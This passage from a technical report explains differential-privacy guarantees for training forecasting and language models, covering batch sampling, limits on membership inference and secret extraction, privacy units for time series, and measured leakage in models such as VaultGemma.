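With q = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 0.00001, as in the example, ε is 1.26 after 100 passes and 2.55 after 400. The best earlier composition theorem gave 9.34 and 24.22 for the same runs. The improvement comes entirely from a better proof, since the noise and the trained model are the same under both analyses.

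Without random batches, the guarantee would be much weaker. If the company went through the windows in a fixed order, each window would be in one known batch per pass. The 100 passes would then give the same guarantee as a single step with a tenth of the noise, an ε of about 13.

Current accountants numerically compute nearly the whole distribution of the privacy loss, and Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, treat the results as exact apart from rounding. But *Privacy Amplification Without Independence* (2026) points out that this software computes the guarantee rather than measuring it. If the training program forms batches differently from what the accountant assumes, the reported ε can be wrong with no visible sign.

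### Later uses of the model

The accounting assumes that the attacker sees the noisy gradient from every step. The final weights are computed from these gradients without using the data again, so the guarantee covers them too. It also covers anything people do with the model afterwards, such as publishing its forecasts, compressing it or training it further on unrelated data. If someone applies a procedure f to the model, the result falls in a set S exactly when the model is one of those that f turns into a member of S. The definition already limits how much one record can change the probability of any set of models, so it limits the effect on the result too, however much computing power f uses.

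Each further use of the original records adds to the privacy loss. This includes training a second model on the same households, or trying ten learning rates and keeping the best result. Abadi and colleagues note that adding up the privacy losses from all the trials is valid, though better methods exist for selecting a single result.

Real attackers seldom see every gradient. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023) tested attacks that try to reconstruct training images from privately trained classifiers. At large values of ε, an attack that used all the gradients had a reconstruction error orders of magnitude smaller than one that had only the final model. Yet a developer generally can't claim a smaller ε by publishing only the final weights. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that hiding the intermediate steps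 does not improve the guarantee without further assumptions.

### Shuffled batches

The most common mismatch between training and accounting is in how batches are sampled. The standard analysis assumes Poisson subsampling, which decides independently whether each record enters each batch. Most training software instead shuffles the data and cuts it into batches of equal size. Abadi and colleagues did this for efficiency in 2016, but analysed the batches as if they were independent samples. Poisson subsampling needs random access to the whole dataset, which is slow when the data do not fit in memory. Its batches also vary in size, which common compilers and specialised chips handle poorly.

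Amplification relies on the attacker not knowing which batch would contain the record. When all batches have the same size, the other records can reveal this. In their proof, Chua and colleagues use an extreme dataset in which every other record pushes the model's update in the same direction. The batch with the target, or with a blank in its place, has one fewer of these records, so the attacker can usually identify it. The researchers show that shuffling often needs much more noise than Poisson subsampling for the same guarantee, although at large values of ε, Poisson subsampling can need more noise than their estimate for shuffling.

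That estimate is a lower limit, and nobody has a tight upper limit. Known upper limits for shuffling are often no better than the limit for a fixed order. For the electricity company, the only safe figure might then be 13, rather than the accountant's 1.26.

Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, measured the gap between claimed and actual privacy. They trained models many times with and without a target record, counted how often an attacker mistook one case for the other, and calculated the smallest ε that could explain the error rates. For a small image classifier with a claimed ε of 1, the result was 3.46 with batches of 100 and 0.96, which is consistent with the claim, with batches of 1,000. Models leaked more when the shuffling was faulty, as in programs that shuffle only part of the data at a time or form the batches first and then shuffle their order.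 With a claimed ε of 0.1, the measured values for these two methods were 0.29 and 1.00 respectively. Annamalai and colleagues found these variants in 2.6% of the public code repositories they checked, all for non-private training. They acknowledge that the gaps often appear only with small batches and powerful attackers, but a DP guarantee should hold in those cases too.

According to *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026), many large-scale implementations still use shuffled batches. Chua and colleagues show that shuffling can be avoided even with a dataset of 46 million advertising records. They assign records to random batches in parallel, pad small batches with blanks and trim the rare oversized ones, with a small correction to δ. At the same noise level, accuracy was about the same as with shuffling.

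A newer option is random allocation, in which each record is used in a fixed number of steps, chosen at random and independently of the other records. For example, a developer can use every record exactly once per pass, as with shuffling, but let the batch sizes vary. *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (2026) reports that random allocation gives slightly better privacy than Poisson subsampling in nearly all settings, for the same Gaussian noise and expected batch size. By contrast, *Privacy Amplification Without Independence* describes a scheme in which each record has the same chance of entering each step as under Poisson subsampling, but a record that enters one step is more likely to enter others. With only four steps, this scheme reaches 3.4 times the Poisson limit.

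### The limit on membership inference

Suppose the training and the accounting do match. Let S be the set of all models for which an attacker would answer "member". If D contains the record and D′ does not, then the probability that training on D gives a model in S is the attack's true positive rate, and the probability for D′ is its false positive rate. The definition of DP turns directly into

$$\text{TPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR}+\delta$$

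*That which we call private* (2019) uses this bound, and Kulynych and Honkela take it as the definition itself. Swapping D and D′ gives a second limit, which takes over when the first exceeds 100%:

$$\text{TPR}\le 1-e^{-\varepsilon}(1-\text{FPR}-\delta)$$

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, and with a negligible δ, the limits are as follows.

| ε | Highest possible true positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% |
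| 1 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 0.74% |
| 4 | 5.5% |
| 8 | 99.97% |

At ε = 1, if members and non-members are equally common, at most 73% of the people the attacker labels as members can be members, however few the attacker labels. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. At ε = 8, the inequality places almost no limit on the attacker's success.

These limits apply to the worst procedure that satisfies a given ε and δ, and DP-SGD usually protects records better. Gomez and colleagues recalculated the guarantee of a published image classifier with an ε of 8 at δ = 0.00001. Based on these two numbers alone, an attack with a false positive rate of 10% could find more than 99.9% of members, but the full analysis caps this at 61%.

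They recommend reporting a different number, μ, from Gaussian differential privacy. A model satisfies it if detecting a member is at least as hard as telling whether a single number came from a standard bell curve or from one shifted by μ standard deviations. The limit is then

$$\text{TPR}\le\Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(\text{FPR})+\mu\bigr)$$

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The image classifier has a μ of 1.57. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this works out at a highest true positive rate of about 6.4%. That is far below 99.97%, but an attacker could still detect members at 64 times the rate of false accusations, so it would be wrong to call the model safe against membership inference.

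Using μ also makes papers easier to compare, because values of ε are comparable only at the same δ. Gomez and colleagues show that Gaussian noise with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ gives more privacy than Gaussian noise with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

A developer can also choose the noise level without setting ε, by directly limiting how well an attack can perform. *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (2026) does this by capping the difference between the attack's true and false positive rates. A cap of 10 percentage points alone would still allow a true positive rate of 10.1% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. A second limit, computed for the same training settings, lowers the maximum true positive rate at that false positive rate to 0.92%.

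### The limit on guessing a secret

Extraction is harder for the attacker because there are more possible answers. Suppose one record contains a secret drawn uniformly from m values, and the attacker knows everything else in the data. Write D_s for the data with secret s, D₀ for the data without the record, and G_s for the set of models that lead the attacker to guess s. The chance of a correct guess is

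$$\frac1m\sum_{s}\Pr(M(D_s)\in G_s)\le\frac1m\sum_{s}\Bigl(e^{\varepsilon}\Pr(M(D_0)\in G_s)+\delta\Bigr)\le\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{m}+\delta$$

The last step works because the attacker makes only one guess, so the probabilities for D₀ add up to at most 1. For nine random digits, m is a billion, and at ε = 8 the first term is about 3 in a million. A blind guess has a one in a billion chance of being right, so the model can improve the attacker's chance by a factor of about 3,000 and the guess will still almost certainly fail.

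At this scale, the common choice of δ = 0.00001 contributes 10 in a million, more than three times as much as the first term. The μ of the image classifier gives a tighter limit here too. Gomez and colleagues explain that the highest true positive rate at a given false positive rate also limits the success of any reconstruction attack whose success rate without the model equals that false positive rate. For nine digits and μ = 1.57, the limit is about 5 in a million in total.

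A similar argument applies to the exposure score from canary tests. If the canary appears in one record, the chance that its exposure reaches b bits is at most

$$e^{\varepsilon}\,2^{-b}+\delta$$

Since e⁸ is about 2^11.5, an ε of 8 does not limit exposures up to about 11.5 bits. The chance of an exposure of 20 bits or more is at most about 0.3%, and the 30 bits needed to rank a nine-digit canary first are extremely unlikely.

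A large ε can therefore stop verbatim extraction and still allow membership inference. The membership attacker only has to answer one yes-or-no question, and a factor of 3,000 is more than enough for that. *Protection Against Reconstruction and Its Applications in Private Federated Learning* (2018) argued that an attacker with little chance of reconstructing the data beforehand still has little chance afterwards, even at a very large ε. In *Defending against Reconstruction Attacks with Rényi Differential Privacy*, Stock, Shilov and colleagues (2022) reach the same conclusion for rare secrets in language models, and report that their limits held in experiments with several models, including GPT-2.

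This protection depends on the secret being hard to guess. If some values are more likely than others, the first term becomes e^ε times the probability of the most likely value. *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (2025) criticises this dependence because a real attack may start from much worse odds. If the most likely value has a prior probability of 1%, the term at ε = 8 is nearly 30, which is no limit on a probability because probabilities can't exceed 1. With only two possible values, such as whether a household was at home, even an ε of 0.7 is too large for this bound to help.

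For secrets with few candidates, ε alone is also a poor guide to the actual risk. Hayes and colleagues gave an attacker ten candidate images, one of which was in the training data, and fixed ε at 4 and the number of training steps at 100. A blind guess would succeed 10% of the time. The formula above gives an upper limit of 5.5 on the attacker's probability of success, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. Their more precise analysis gave a limit of about 20% when each step used 1% of the data and about 35% when it used nearly all of it. Their attacks came close to both limits, succeeding about 15% and 32% of the time. So two models with the same ε and δ can differ considerably in how much they reveal.

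All these limits apply only to a secret that appears in a single record. If it appears in k records, ε is effectively multiplied by k. At ε = 8, three copies of a nine-digit number are enough for e^{kε} to exceed a billion, so the bound no longer rules out extraction. Forecasting datasets with overlapping windows normally repeat data across records in this way.

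## What the guarantee protects when the data are time series

In forecasting, the record that DP-SGD protects is usually one window. This is convenient to implement, but customers would not recognise a window as their data. In the electricity data that Johansson and colleagues used, a household's 15,000 readings yield 14,881 windows, each with 100 readings of context and 20 of target. A reading from the middle of the series appears in 120 of them. A guarantee for one window therefore protects that reading much less than it protects the window, and it protects the household even less.

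### How the guarantee weakens across several records

To cover a reading, the guarantee has to compare training with and without all the windows that contain it. We can get from one dataset to the other by removing the windows one at a time and applying the definition of DP at each step. Let D₀ be the full data and D_k the data without the k windows. Then

$$\Pr(M(D_0)\in S)\le e^{k\varepsilon}\,\Pr(M(D_k)\in S)+\delta\left(1+e^{\varepsilon}+\dots+e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}\right)$$

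This rule is called group privacy. The total ε grows in proportion to the number of windows, and δ grows much faster. If each window has an ε of 1 and a δ of 0.00001, two windows together have an ε of 2 and a δ of about 0.000037. With 13 windows the δ term exceeds 1, so the inequality holds for any procedure, including one that published the data. A reading with 120 windows is far above that threshold. To give a whole household an ε of 1 this way, the company would need a per-window ε of about 0.00007.

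Group privacy is a worst-case rule that does not account for how training draws its batches. Suppose each window enters a batch with probability 0.01, independently of the others. A batch then contains 1.2 of the reading's 120 windows on average, and fewer than one batch in a hundred contains more than four. The reading is still much more exposed than a single window, because a batch has a 70% chance of containing at least one of the reading's windows, compared with 1% for any particular window. Schuchardt and colleagues criticise earlier work on private time-series models both for underestimating the leakage by using the per-window guarantee for a reading, and for overestimating it by assuming that every window contains every sensitive reading.

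### Choosing what to protect

Four privacy units are common for series, and the household's hourly readings can illustrate each of them:

- Window-level privacy covers one training example, such as the five days that start at midnight on a particular Monday. The five days that start an hour later are a different record.
- Event-level privacy covers one time step, such as consumption between 3 and 4 a.m. on one Tuesday, in every window where it appears.
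- w-event privacy covers any stretch of up to w consecutive time steps. With hourly readings and w = 168, it covers a week's holiday.
- User-level privacy covers everything one person or household contributed, which here means all 15,000 readings.

*Differentially Private Event Sequences over Infinite Streams* (Kellaris, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2014) introduced w-event privacy for services that publish statistics continuously, such as the number of commuters at each place in a city. Event-level privacy hides a single visit but not a commuter's route through several places. User-level privacy hides every visit but needs unlimited noise if the service never stops publishing. With w-event privacy, the ε values used within any w consecutive time steps must add up to no more than the total ε, so the noise depends on w and not on how long the service runs.

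The weakness of w-event privacy is that it does not hide what several separate stretches of one person's data reveal together. With w = 24, it hides any one evening a family spends away from home, but not that they are away every Friday. The right w depends on how long a sensitive episode lasts, which differs from person to person. *Personalized w-Event Privacy for Infinite Stream Estimation* (2026) therefore lets each user set their own privacy requirements.

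Schuchardt and colleagues define "user-level" more narrowly. Their w-user-level privacy covers any w time steps of one series, consecutive or not. In their example of daily patient numbers at several hospitals, 14-event-level privacy protects a stay of up to 14 days, and 14-user-level privacy also protects several shorter stays that add up to 14 days. Neither covers a patient who visits two hospitals, because that patient changes two series. For a household with its own meter, 14-user-level privacy covers only 14 of the 15,000 readings.

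### Structured subsampling

The standard analysis of DP-SGD does not fit forecasting software, which draws series first and then windows. Schuchardt and colleagues calculate the privacy of this procedure, in which each training step has three stages:

1. Draw some of the N series at random, without drawing any series twice in the same step.
2. From each chosen series, cut λ windows at random starting points.
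3. Split each window into a context of length L_C and a target of length L_F.

The rest of the step is ordinary DP-SGD, with one clipped gradient per window.

A reading can affect a step only if the program draws its series and then cuts a window that contains it. With a batch of Λ windows and one window per series, the probability of drawing a given series is

$$\rho=\frac{\Lambda}{N}$$

Given that the program has drawn the series, the probability that the window contains a particular reading is at most

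$$r=\frac{L_C+L_F}{L-L_F+1}$$

where L is the length of the series. The numerator counts the positions a reading can have in a window. The denominator counts the possible starting points, after the program has put L_C zeros in front of the series so that even the first readings can serve as targets. For the household, the zeros raise the number of starting points from 14,881 to 14,981, and r is 120/14,981, or about 0.008.

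One of the paper's numerical examples has 320 series and 32 windows per batch, so ρ = 0.1. The series are long enough that r is also 0.1, so a given reading has a 0.01 probability of entering a training step.

When a reading does enter, changing its value can turn the window's clipped gradient from length C in one direction to length C in the opposite direction. The sum then moves by 2C, twice as far as when one record is added or removed. Measured in units of C, the attacker's task is at worst to tell these two distributions apart:

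$$P=(1-\rho r)\,\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)+\rho r\,\mathcal N(2,\sigma^2),\qquad Q=\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

P is a mixture of two bell curves. Most of the time the reading plays no part and the output comes from the same curve as Q. With probability ρr it comes from a curve shifted by 2. The smallest valid δ for a given ε is

$$\delta(\varepsilon)=\max_S\,\bigl[P(S)-e^{\varepsilon}Q(S)\bigr]$$

where S ranges over all sets of outputs. Schuchardt and colleagues prove that this result is tight, so no smaller δ would hold for every dataset and model.

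Sampling greatly reduces δ. With σ = 1 and ε = 1, one training step has a δ of 0.51 if the reading is certain to enter it. If training draws a tenth of the series but the reading is in every window, δ is 0.020. If the reading is also in only a tenth of the windows (r = 0.1), δ falls to 0.00027.

### From one reading to a whole household

The same formulas cover larger units with a different r. A stretch of w consecutive readings overlaps with up to L_C + L_F + w − 1 windows. If the w readings can be anywhere in the series, they overlap with up to w(L_C + L_F) windows, because they may be so far apart that no window contains two of them. Neither number can exceed the total number of starting points.

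The table applies this to the household, with σ = 4, 10,000 training steps and a tenth of all households drawn at each step. Over so many steps the privacy losses add up to roughly a bell curve, so the whole run has a Gaussian DP value of about

$$\mu\approx\rho r\sqrt{T\left(e^{4/\sigma^2}-1\right)}$$

where T is the number of steps. The last column converts μ into the highest true positive rate an attacker could reach at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

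| Protected unit | Starting points affected | r | Approximate μ | Highest true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 120 | 0.8% | 0.04 | 0.12% |
| 24 consecutive readings | 143 | 1.0% | 0.05 | 0.12% |
| 24 readings anywhere | 2,880 | 19% | 1.0 | 1.9% |
| The whole series | 14,981 | 100% | 5.3 | 99% |

All four rows describe the same trained model. A company could truthfully report that an attacker can learn almost nothing about any single hour or day, even though the guarantee doesn't rule out an attacker detecting with near certainty whether the household was in the data. Protecting a full day is only slightly harder than protecting an hour, because a window that contains one reading usually contains its neighbours too. Protecting scattered readings is much harder. Once a unit contains 125 scattered readings, r reaches 1 and the guarantee covers the whole series.

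At that point only the random choice of households amplifies privacy, and the random choice of windows no longer does. User-level privacy therefore improves with more households but not with longer series. If the company had 32,000 households instead of 320 and still drew 32 at each step, ρ would be 0.001 and the household's μ would fall from 5.3 to about 0.05.

### Why one window per series is best

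A developer can fill a batch of 32 with one window from each of 32 series or, say, two from each of 16. With r = 0.1 and 320 series, the second option slightly lowers the chance that a given reading enters a step, from 1% to 0.95%, because each series is drawn less often. But in about one step in 2,000, both windows from its series contain the reading, and changing it can then move the sum by 4C instead of 2C.

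These rare double exposures matter because privacy losses add up over training. Schuchardt and colleagues compared the options numerically and found that more windows per series gave a smaller δ after a single step when ε was below 0.1. After 100 steps, one window per series was better throughout the range they tested, even though they used optimistic estimates for the alternatives. They also prove that one window is best for a single pass through the series in a fixed order, but their evidence for series drawn at random is numerical.

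Drawing series at random also gave more privacy than using them in a fixed order, both after one pass and after ten. This was true even though random drawing can use the same series in several of the ten steps in a pass, instead of exactly one.

Developers who want to protect whole users can also use methods from work on language models. Schuchardt and colleagues describe two that appear in both *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* (Charles, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) and *Mind the Privacy Unit!* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024). The first limits the number of texts per person, trains on the pooled texts with ordinary DP-SGD and applies group privacy. The second samples people, averages the gradients of several texts by each person, and clips this average before adding noise. This treats each person as one record, so the standard accounting applies.

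With electricity data, the second method would let a company use many windows from a household in one step, while the household still contributes only one clipped gradient. If the company clipped ten windows separately, changing the household's data could move the sum by up to 20C. Choosing the texts or windows at random adds no privacy here, because a user-level guarantee must hold even if all of that user's data differ.

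### Adding noise to the readings

Schuchardt and colleagues also use the split between context and target to strengthen the guarantee. Suppose a protected person can change any reading by at most v. Each time the training program uses a window, it adds fresh random noise to the readings, with a standard deviation of s times v. The noisy versions of the original and changed readings then follow overlapping bell curves, so the program sometimes receives the same value either way, and the change has no effect on that training step.

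If context and target get the same amount of noise, the probability ρr in the mixture shrinks by the factor

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{2s}\right)-1$$

which is 0.38 for s = 1 and 0.08 for s = 5. In the example with ρr = 0.01, the effective probability falls to 0.0038 and 0.0008 respectively.

Adding noise to the targets alone protects a reading only when it is a target. The household's reading is a target in 20 of 120 positions, so even unlimited noise on the targets would reduce its exposure by only a sixth. The benefit is larger for models with a short context and a long forecast.

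This method works best when each person contributes little to a large total. One patient changes a hospital's daily count by one, so a little noise is enough. A household's own meter records only that household's consumption, so v has to be as large as the biggest plausible change in it. Noise on that scale would hide much of what the model is supposed to learn.

None of these guarantees covers the readings that a company enters into the finished model. If the company uses a household's latest 100 readings to forecast its next 20, the forecast can reveal something about those 100 readings, however privately the company trained the model. Schuchardt and colleagues treat this as a separate problem that requires adding noise to the model's input at the time of the forecast.

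### When neighbouring readings reveal each other

Correlation between readings weakens event-level privacy in a way that the calculations so far do not capture. Suppose a family is away for a week and its consumption stays low. Event-level privacy limits what the model can reveal about Wednesday at 3 p.m. through that one reading. But the readings at 2 p.m. and 4 p.m. also influence the model, and an attacker who learns that they were low can guess that the 3 p.m. reading was low too.

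In *Quantifying Differential Privacy in Continuous Data Release under Temporal Correlations*, Cao, Yoshikawa and colleagues (2017) calculate how much correlation over time adds to the privacy loss when a service regularly publishes noisy counts of people at each location. If one person's location at one time is changed, two counts change by one each, and the service adds enough noise to hide this with a given ε. Now suppose the roads take everyone at location 4 to location 5 next. Changing a person's location at one time then also changes their next location, so four counts change, and the same noise gives only 2ε.

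Real movements are less predictable, so Cao and colleagues describe them with a Markov chain, in which a person's next location depends only on the current one. They assume that the attacker knows the probabilities of each move. The leakage about a person's location at time t is then

$$\text{leakage}_t=B_t+F_t-\varepsilon_t$$

where B_t is what the attacker learns from all counts up to time t, and F_t what the attacker learns from the counts at time t and later. Both include the count at time t, so the formula subtracts its ε once.

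Suppose a service publishes ten counts with an ε of 0.1 each. If a person's location at one time is independent of their location at any other time, the leakage about each location is 0.1. If the person never moves, all ten counts carry the same information and the leakage is 1. An intermediate example has two places. A person now at the first place was also there at the previous time with a probability of 80%, and a person now at the second was certainly at the second at the previous time. B_t reaches 0.50 by the tenth count and would level off at about 0.65 if the service continued. F_t behaves in the same way for moves forward in time, so the leakage about a past location keeps growing as the service publishes new counts.

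In general, event-level leakage over T time steps is between ε and Tε. At Tε, a single reading is protected no better than the person's whole history.

A larger privacy unit helps with this problem. Cao and colleagues prove that for a stretch of several time steps, correlation adds leakage only at the two ends, because the guarantee already accounts for the steps in between. In the intermediate example, with the same probabilities in both directions, the leakage about a single time step can rise from 0.1 to about 1.2, a factor of 12. For a stretch of 24 steps, it can rise from 2.4 to about 3.5, a factor of less than 1.5. User-level leakage stays at Tε regardless of the correlations, because the comparison changes the person's entire history at once and leaves no correlated readings from that person to reveal the change.

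The calculation is for published counts and assumes that the attacker's model of people's movements is correct. Its numbers do not apply directly to a trained forecasting model, but its reasoning does. Readings from a household depend strongly on each other, so an event-level ε is a poor measure of what an attacker can learn about an hour or an evening. User-level privacy avoids this problem but reduces accuracy, as the table shows.

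### When people reveal each other

User-level privacy does not remove correlations between people's data. Suppose ten households share a cable, so that a power cut affects all of them or none, and a company trains a model on their data with a user-level ε of 0.5 and a negligible δ. Changing one household's data can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about 1.65. But an attacker who knows about the cable compares a world in which all ten households had a power cut with one in which none did. Group privacy limits the factor between those two worlds only to e⁵, or about 148.

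*No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (Kifer and Machanavajjhala, 2011) shows more generally that no method can offer both privacy and useful results without assumptions about how the data arose. In the example, DP's guarantee still holds for each household, because the other nine would reveal the power cut even if the tenth had never been in the data. But DP does not guarantee that nobody can learn anything about a household.

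*Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies* (Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues, 2020) applies this argument to membership inference. The limit on the true positive rate in the previous section comes from comparing two training runs that differ in only one record. The paper considers a model trained on patients from one hospital and an attacker trying to distinguish them from patients at other hospitals. If the hospitals treat different kinds of patients, every training record provides some evidence about which hospital the data came from. In the extreme case where all of a hospital's n records are identical, switching to another hospital's data changes all n records, and the factor e^ε becomes e^{nε}.

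They tested this with small neural networks trained on tables of personal data. In the most artificial test, a clustering algorithm split US census records into two dissimilar groups, one used for training and the other as non-members. At ε = 1, the usual limit on the gap between the true and false positive rates is 46 percentage points. Standard attacks achieved a gap close to 100 points, although they did not deliberately exploit the correlations. More natural divisions had smaller effects. Attacks on models trained on heart patients from one hospital worked significantly better when the non-members came from other hospitals than when the researchers mixed all the patients. The difference was modest for a large set of Texas hospital records.

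These attacks may detect membership of a group more than the presence of a particular person in the training data. They flag records that the model predicts well, and a patient from the same hospital who was not in the training data would probably get a similar score. In a test where the training data contained too many men or too many women, the models were about as accurate on new people with the same mix as on the training data, so an attacker would wrongly identify many of the new people as members. When the training data consisted only of men, the attack did worse than guessing because women's incomes were easier to predict. The results therefore show that an attacker can exceed the usual limit when members and non-members differ as groups, but they are weaker evidence that the attacker can pick out individuals within a group.

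Records in a time series usually depend on each other. Humphries and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Gomrokchi and colleagues on reinforcement learning, in which correlation over time played a major role in the success of membership attacks. The window-level attacks by Johansson and colleagues depend on a similar effect. Their member windows come from training households and their non-member windows from other households. The training data therefore contain thousands of overlapping windows from the same household as each member window, but none from the household of a non-member window. If a company trained with a per-window ε of 1, the limit for the whole household would apply to this attack, rather than the per-window limit of a 0.27% true positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate.

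Making the household the privacy unit solves this problem and also covers family members who share a meter. Extending the unit to a street or district would cover neighbours too, but would quickly reduce the number of units. With ten districts, each step has to use at least one of them, so ρ can't be lower than 0.1. At the noise level and number of steps in the table, this brings the highest true positive rate back to 99%, now for detecting a whole district.

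## How much leakage remains after private training

A DP guarantee covers the worst possible record and the strongest possible attacker, so real attacks on a privately trained model usually reveal less than the guarantee allows. Researchers measure the difference by attacking privately trained models, and it varies with the model, the data and the attack. Most of the evidence so far comes from text models.

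### An early test on text

Carlini and colleagues tested DP-SGD on the same small LSTM that had memorised a planted social security number. They planted one canary in the financial news and trained the network for 100 passes with a clipping norm of 10 and a δ of 10⁻⁹, varying the amount of noise. Most runs used RMSProp, which adapts the step size for each weight, because it gave much better accuracy than plain gradient descent.

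| Training | ε | Test loss | Estimated exposure (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 1.17 | 31.0 |
| Private | 1,000,000,000 | 1.26 | 2.8 |
| Private | 200,000,000 | 1.32 | 3.2 |
| Private | 89 | 1.34 | 2.1 |
| Private | 5.26 | 1.41 | 1.8 |
| Private | 1.21 | 1.59 | 2.3 |
| Private | 0.65 | 1.69 | 1.1 |

They could extract the canary only from the ordinary network. The private networks' exposures are close to chance. A canary with no influence on a model has an average exposure of 1.4 bits. The six private networks average 2.2 bits, and six canaries with no influence would average at least that much about one time in ten. The table therefore can't show whether exposure fell along with ε. The effect on accuracy is clearer, with test loss 8% above the ordinary network's at the largest ε and 44% above it at the smallest.

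Carlini and colleagues were surprised that the canary stayed hidden even at very large values of ε. At ε = 5.26, the guarantee means the model can raise an attacker's chance of guessing the canary by a factor of at most about 190, which is negligible when there are a billion candidates. At ε = 89, the permitted factor is far larger than a billion, so the guarantee no longer rules out extraction. For the three runs with the largest ε, the only evidence of safety is the measured exposure.

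One explanation the paper offers is that ε is only an upper limit on the leakage. Better proofs had already lowered such limits by orders of magnitude without any change to the training. The paper also suggests that a little clipping and noise is enough to weaken the signal from a unique record. But the experiment did not include a network trained with clipping alone, so it doesn't show how much the noise contributed. It also covers only one random secret, in a network with 600,000 weights.

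### VaultGemma

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights. *VaultGemma* (VaultGemma team, 2025) describes it as the largest open-weight model yet trained with DP from the start. The team trained it on the same 13 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific articles as one of Google's earlier Gemma 2 models. Training took 100,000 steps with a noise multiplier of 0.61 and an average of 518,000 sequences per batch. Large batches help because DP-SGD adds noise once per batch, so each example's share of it is small.

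The guarantee covers sequences of 1,024 tokens, with an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The team packed short documents into one sequence and split long ones across several, so the privacy unit does not correspond to a document or a person. They also drew more heavily on better sources, using some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee counts each copy separately. If seven copies end up in seven sequences, group privacy gives that document an ε of 14 and a δ of about 0.00002. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the guarantee limits an attacker to a true positive rate of 0.74% for a single sequence, but sets effectively no limit at ε = 14.

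The δ is also less strict than it looks. Thirteen trillion tokens fill about 12.7 billion sequences, so δ is slightly above 1/n, where n is the number of sequences, instead of far below it. This weakens the stated guarantee but is not evidence of a leak.

To test for memorisation, the VaultGemma team took about a million samples of training text, gave the model 50 tokens of each and compared its next 50 tokens with the original. They counted identical continuations as exact memorisation and those that differed by up to 10% as approximate memorisation. They detected neither kind in VaultGemma, but found some memorisation in every non-private Gemma model they tested. With no cases in a million samples, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3 in a million for text sampled in this way. At that rate, about 38,000 of 12.7 billion sequences could still be memorised.

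A broad sample can also miss the sequences that a model is most likely to memorise. Diwan, Wang and Alabi make this criticism in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* and independently investigate memorisation in VaultGemma.

Even if such a test finds memorised text, the guarantee can still hold. Suppose a model with an ε of 2 reproduced 7% of a set of sequences, each of which occurred only once in its training data. This would be possible only if models could reproduce at least about 1% of the sequences without having trained on them, for instance because the text is predictable. The guarantee is too weak to set any useful limit for text that occurs in many sequences, such as software licences that appear on thousands of web pages or personal details that other people have copied widely.

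VaultGemma is much less capable than a recent non-private model of the same size. On some benchmarks its scores are closer to those of GPT-2, a model from 2019. The table gives scores on four standard tests, where higher is better.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
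| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Some of the gap comes from Gemma 3's newer training recipe rather than from privacy. The large difference on factual questions is still what one would expect from DP, since many facts appear in only a few training sequences.

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, asked models to write encyclopaedia articles, then split each article into individual claims and checked them against Wikipedia. VaultGemma's articles were less accurate than those of the non-private Gemma models. One of these, Gemma 2 2B, was trained on data matching VaultGemma's but has about twice as many weights.

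### Private fine-tuning

Developers can also start from an ordinary pretrained model and use DP only for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts it to their own data. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* describes fine-tuning a large code-completion model this way, and Sinha (2026), in *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, presents a workflow for adapting Google's Gemma models to a company's data. The VaultGemma team warn that calling such a model private can be misleading, because the guarantee covers the fine-tuning data but not the original training data.

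Ramesh and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-J, a language model with six billion weights, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI topics that were mostly too recent for its original training data. When the model then wrote about these topics, 37.7% of its claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 33.8% after private fine-tuning at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The figure was 32.9% before any fine-tuning, so the model showed no sign of having learned anything about the topics at ε = 8. Measuring how well the model predicts text, the usual test of a language model's quality, did not reveal the problem. On science articles, the model trained at ε = 16 often predicted the text better than the non-private one but made more false claims.

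Models fine-tuned at the same ε can also memorise very different amounts. In *Empirical Privacy Variance*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 models on profiles of fictional authors, then asked the models which genre each author wrote in. They varied the batch size, number of steps and learning rate, adjusted the noise to keep ε and δ fixed, and discarded models with poor accuracy. At ε = 8, some of the remaining models gave the correct genre for more than 80% of the authors, while others did so for very few. Larger batches, more steps and higher learning rates all tended to increase memorisation.

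The high figure comes from a dataset that Hu and colleagues had enlarged fourfold by paraphrasing, so each genre appeared in several records and the guarantee for a single record did not cover it. Even so, leakage varies so much between models that a test of one is weak evidence about another. If a regulator tested a model with an ε of 8, found it acceptable and approved every model with an ε of 8 or less, some of those could leak more than the one it tested.

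### Attacks on forecasting models

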